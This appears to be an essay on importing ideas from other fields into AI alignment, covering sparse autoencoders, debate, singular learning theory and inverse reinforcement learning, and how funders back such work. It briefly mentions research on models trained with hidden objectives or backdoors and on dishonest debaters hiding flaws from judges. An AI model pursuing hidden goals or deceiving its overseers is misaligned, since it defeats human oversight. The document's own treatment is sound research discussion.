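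Researchers who try to understand the insides of neural networks later ran into a related problem. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull the concepts apart. It is a small network that learns to describe the activity of a larger one as a mixture of "features", and its training minimises

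reconstruction error + *λ* × total feature activity

The first term keeps the description accurate. The second, weighted by *λ*, penalises using many features at once, so most are zero at any moment. If this works, each active feature stands for something a person can recognise.

Machine-learning specialists, who had used sparse coding since the 2000s, helped to bring it from neuroscience to the study of language models. In 2021 Olshausen himself applied it to language models with Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic separately showed that sparse autoencoders could find recognisable features in small language models. A year later, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost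 every answer.

Results from 2025 were mixed. A Google DeepMind team tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests and found that a linear probe, a much simpler tool that looks for one direction in the model's activity, did better. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In the same month, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a hidden objective into a model and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Since the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

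In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy described sparse autoencoders as the most widely studied way to find features, and asked for alternatives. It also said that researchers had found few cases in which any method of looking inside a model beat methods that only observe its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders have therefore been a very successful import as a research topic, but their contribution to safety is less certain.

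### Interactive proofs and AI debate

Complexity theorists study how hard it is to solve problems or check their answers. In the 1980s they began to analyse interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power who may be lying. By 1990 they had shown that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

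This resembles the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. All three worked on machine learning at OpenAI, and Christiano had also trained in theoretical computer science.

Debate can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose one system gives a total for a list of 1,024 numbers and the other says the total is wrong. The first must then give a total for each half of the list, and the second picks the half it disputes. After ten rounds only one number remains, and the judge can check it directly. An honest debater can always expose a false total this way, even though the judge never adds up the list.

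The 2018 paper tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two competing systems chose the pixels. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tried debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% of the time without help. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used AI judges and a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than having a single AI system argue for an answer it had been assigned, but it beat letting the judge answer alone only on some tasks.

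In the example with the numbers, the honest debater can find the mistake at every step. In a long argument about biology or software, a dishonest debater might hide a flaw so well that neither side can find it. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a new form of debate to address this problem. Its guarantees depend on further assumptions. Resolution, which Irving now leads, points to another gap between proof and practice. A debate may have a safe outcome when both sides play perfectly, but this doesn't help if ordinary training never produces such players.

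Eight years after it was proposed, debate is an active research programme with stronger theory than practical evidence. Related ideas still attract money. According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project is funding LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to develop a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, to explain which solutions a learning system tends to find. It starts from the fact that some solutions tolerate more error than others.

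If a model has one adjustable number, *w*, and its error is *w*², the error stays below 0.0001 for *w* between −0.01 and 0.01. If the error is *w*⁴ instead, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, ten times as wide. The theory's measure of this is the learning coefficient, *λ*, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. (This *λ* is unrelated to the weight in a sparse autoencoder.) A lower coefficient means that a wider range of values keeps the error low, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

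The statistician Sumio Watanabe showed that a learner who follows Bayesian statistics will, roughly, prefer the solution with the smallest value of

*n* × error + *λ* × log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples. The table applies this to two invented solutions, one more accurate and one simpler.

| | Error | *λ* | Value at 1,000 examples | Value at 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
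| More accurate | 0.100 | 50 | 445 | 10,576 |
| Simpler | 0.110 | 20 | 248 | 11,230 |

The learner starts with the simpler solution and switches to the accurate one at about 31,000 examples. If a similar switch happens in real neural networks, a model could change how it works quite suddenly during training. Alignment researchers would want to know when that happens and what the new solution does in unfamiliar situations.

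The idea crossed between fields twice. Watanabe, a specialist in statistical learning, brought the geometry into learning theory and published a book on it in 2009. Daniel Murfet, a pure mathematician who later gave up a tenured post, helped bring the theory into alignment. The research organisation Timaeus started in 2023 to pursue this work, with the wider aim of using "deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences".

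In early experiments, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient of a language model with about three million parameters as it trained, and used changes in the estimate to divide the training into stages. Timaeus later hoped to measure how easily someone could undo a model's safety training or break through its safeguards, and to detect hidden backdoors. It had not yet achieved these aims when it described them.

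Resolution, which Timaeus joined in 2026, says Murfet's work now connects pure theory to applications in models with billions of parameters. But it also says that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build their most advanced models. It adds that singular learning theory might show developers when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

### An import that lost ground

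Inverse reinforcement learning was once a leading candidate for aligning AI. The idea has roots in control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 under what conditions you can infer a system's goal from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 2000. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues used the idea to describe a robot that tries to satisfy a person's goals without knowing what they are. Such a robot has a reason to let people correct it, because it can learn about those goals from their corrections.

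The difficulty is that people make mistakes. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate people's goals from their errors, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Companies instead adopted a more direct method, in which they ask people to compare a model's answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. The older idea is no longer central to how companies align their leading models, but some researchers still use it. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train an assistant that helps people build things in the game Minecraft.

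The method that replaced it also contains an import, since it usually turns comparisons into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Few people would now call that formula an idea from another field. Successful imports can become too familiar to notice, and failed ones may leave no record. Four cases chosen because they are well known therefore can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they could be the best of 20 attempts or of 2,000.

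### What the alignment literature shows

No published study appears to have scored alignment papers for atypical or first-time combinations. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped the field's concerns by looking at which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, but it did not compare unusual papers with ordinary ones.

The closest evidence shows that AI safety research is concentrated on a few subjects. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and 72% were on interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, or alignment training. Interpretability alone accounted for 761. Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and only about 1% studied people.

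The study also found that 97.1% of the papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing. The remaining 63 came from three ethics venues. Because the count includes no papers from economics or neuroscience journals, this figure is weak evidence about other fields.

Combinations would be hard to measure in this literature. The usual scores depend on journals, but machine-learning researchers mostly publish at large conferences, where papers on very different subjects appear together. Alignment researchers also publish important work as blog posts, which citation databases often leave out.

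### Do the findings about science apply?

Uzzi and colleagues found that papers did best when they added a few unusual sources to a conventional base. The concentration described in *Whose Safety?* suggests that alignment has such a base, since most researchers already share the methods and standards of machine learning. AE Studio, however, describes the field as having no agreed framework. If the pattern holds for alignment, it favours work that is mostly ordinary machine learning with one idea from elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders fit that description well, but they are famous partly because machine-learning researchers found them easy to use.

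A larger problem is that citations measure how much attention research gets, not how much it improves safety. Sparse autoencoders would count as a great success in a study of citations, whether or not they help catch a dangerous model. Researchers could also cite an idea heavily because it makes AI systems more capable. AE Studio accepts that some of its own proposals could do harm as well as good, since technology that makes people more competent would also help malicious people.

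Time is another difficulty. Highly novel papers took about four years to gain a citation advantage, whereas Resolution discusses influencing AI development in the next two or three. Good ideas can spread faster, as when sparse autoencoders went from small models to one of Anthropic's leading systems within a year. But more than three decades passed before interactive proofs were used in alignment, and debate has been in development for eight years.

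The general evidence also doesn't cover failures that look like successes. Most failed papers do little harm, but an alignment method that wrongly certifies a model as safe could lead a company to release that model. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio, similarly argues that anyone who places many bets must limit how badly each one can go, and that some research could make matters worse.

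As researchers test more unusual ideas, they are more likely to accept a method that doesn't work, unless testing improves. Suppose that two of 100 proposed methods work, and a test passes 90% of good methods and 10% of bad ones. On average, it will pass about 1.8 good methods and 9.8 bad ones, so only about 16% of the methods that pass will work. If researchers add a second test that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 62% of the methods that pass both will work.

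Alignment researchers don't seem to do this kind of checking often. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which reported independent verification of its results. Even allowing for the small sample, the share of all alignment papers that report it is probably below 28%.

### If AI systems do the research

Automated research could change this calculation by greatly reducing the resources each attempt takes. Resolution is betting on this and wants AI systems to explore many ideas in parallel. It cites improved coding agents and the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as signs that AI systems are now capable enough to help.

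Resolution expects theory to be especially useful here, because researchers can check an automated result against both a proof and an experiment, as in the example above. Resolution also hopes that different fields will solve each other's problems. For example, learning theory might show which debate outcomes training can reach, and complexity theorists might settle conjectures that arise from attempts to explain neural networks.

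But the two checks may not be independent, because a proof starts from assumptions about the model, and an experiment designed around the same assumptions could share their flaws. Resolution expects its theories to be simplified, so even a formal proof would leave doubt about a real system. It also says that today's AI models lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that automation may not work in time.

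That judgement will become more valuable as attempts become easier. AI could let a mathematician with no engineering experience test an idea on a real model, which would remove one advantage that machine-learning specialists have. It could also let those specialists use ideas from mathematics without consulting a mathematician.

### The Alignment Project

The British government's Alignment Project is the clearest attempt to fund ideas from other fields. In *The Alignment Project*, the government advertised for "researchers across many fields who may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* organises the project's research agenda by discipline, so an economist can begin with a question about economics. This should make it easier to move into alignment, since the economist can apply familiar expertise to a new problem.

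The project offered grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. It received applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, for a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 per grant. With one of these grants, the physicist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method based on the conservation of energy. Ordinary training may settle on any of many solutions, but their method should reach each one with a known probability, which could make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

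UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Proposals must pass all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). If a typical proposal had an independent 80% chance of passing each criterion, its chance of passing all five would be 33%. Lowering the chance on feasibility to 50% for a bold proposal, or on innovation for a dull one, would reduce the overall chance to 20%. The rule therefore disadvantages both bold and dull proposals, which is safer than choosing on feasibility alone but not ideal for a funder who wants variance.

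Other terms are less suited to newcomers. Funded work usually lasts six to 24 months, or four to six if UK AISI pays for it directly. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones, and can ask for part of the money back if they have no valid reason for not finishing. It won't pay for training, because it expects teams to have the skills already. An outsider who needs a year to learn machine learning would therefore need other funding or a collaborator who already knows it.

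The project offers some of that help. Each shortlisted applicant works for several weeks with an alignment researcher, who helps improve the proposal but has no vote on it. After the award they stay in contact, typically through monthly calls. This is close to the arrangement that looks most promising in the evidence on outsiders, in which a newcomer works with people who already know the problem.

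The 60 grants were announced in February 2026, so it is too early to judge them. A two-year project that began then would run until 2028. A second round was due in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

One of the project's partners, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), selects projects differently in its own programmes. Outside experts score proposals, but ARIA's *Project review and selection process* says none of them can advance or reject an applicant. The programme director makes the recommendation, so an idea needs to convince one informed person rather than a panel.

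### Coefficient Giving and hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone.

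In principle, Open Philanthropy has been willing to fund high-risk, potentially high-impact work for a decade. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", it said that it would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected benefit was large enough. It would not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because either requirement would rule out many of the largest successes.

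The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, still rejects consensus and lets experienced staff approve some grants quickly. It is more cautious in other ways. It looks for people with strong track records and won't fund a project if staff can't say what success would look like. It warns that its estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer project. An unknown researcher with a vague but original idea could easily fail these tests.

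In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on grants of $50,000 to $5 million, with most single projects lasting between six months and two years. Applicants first wrote only 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks, so proposing an unusual idea took little time.

But the call listed 21 research areas and said they leaned towards subjects that its evaluators knew. Applicants could propose "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", but the call set a high bar for these and advised applicants who had a choice to propose something else. That may have been sensible if the staff couldn't tell good moonshots from bad ones. Smaller funders have similar concerns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* and Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* both include feasibility as a criterion.

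In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made a very different kind of bet by committing $160 million to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation.

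A single grant can still support many projects. Resolution plans to give several research directors their own teams and wide freedom over what to study. Bringing them together should help ideas cross between fields, but could also make their projects more likely to fail together. The directors will share a leader, a main funder and a belief that theory and automation can work in time. If that belief is wrong, many of the projects will fail.

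### Small bets and fellowships

Timaeus reached Resolution through increasingly large grants. It received $143,000 in August 2023 from Manifund's regranting programme, which gives individuals a budget to award as they choose (Manifund, *Regranting in 2026*, 2026). In January 2025 it received $1.56 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation (Good Ventures, *Timaeus*, 2025). This resembles staged funding, although nobody planned it as a single scheme.

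Manifund calculates that if its first grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting altogether. This is a questionable measure of success because it is based on money raised from later funders, not progress in making AI safe. If those funders have misjudged singular learning theory, the calculation includes their mistake. Manifund also argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme. A few successes can show that some small grants led to large organisations, but readers would need to know about the failures too to judge how often this happens.

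Letting one person decide favours high-variance research, for the same reason a golden ticket does. In 2025, 13 people gave away $2 million this way. But many of them work in AI safety, so they may be better at spotting a promising young researcher in their own circle than at spotting an economist they don't know.

Fellowships can reach people earlier. The PIBBSS fellowship, which began in 2022, pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in fields such as biology, physics and the social sciences with alignment mentors for about three months. The organisation behind it also supported Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who worked with the physicist Paul Riechers and others to apply computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to language models. They used the theory to predict a geometric pattern inside a small language model, and then found the pattern. Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex,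 which Resolution lists among the theory organisations that are now expanding.

Three months is long enough to find out whether an idea deserves more work, but seldom enough to finish it, so fellows need somewhere to go next. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and worries that recruiting experienced researchers could leave fewer opportunities for those at an earlier stage.

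None of these funders has published the share of its alignment grants that became major successes. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study counting the major successes among Open Philanthropy's grants. The count would need to cover many grants to be informative. If 2% of projects are major successes, a group of 60 has about a 30% chance of containing none, and if 5% are, the chance is about 5%. A first round with no breakthrough would therefore be weak evidence that the funder had chosen badly.
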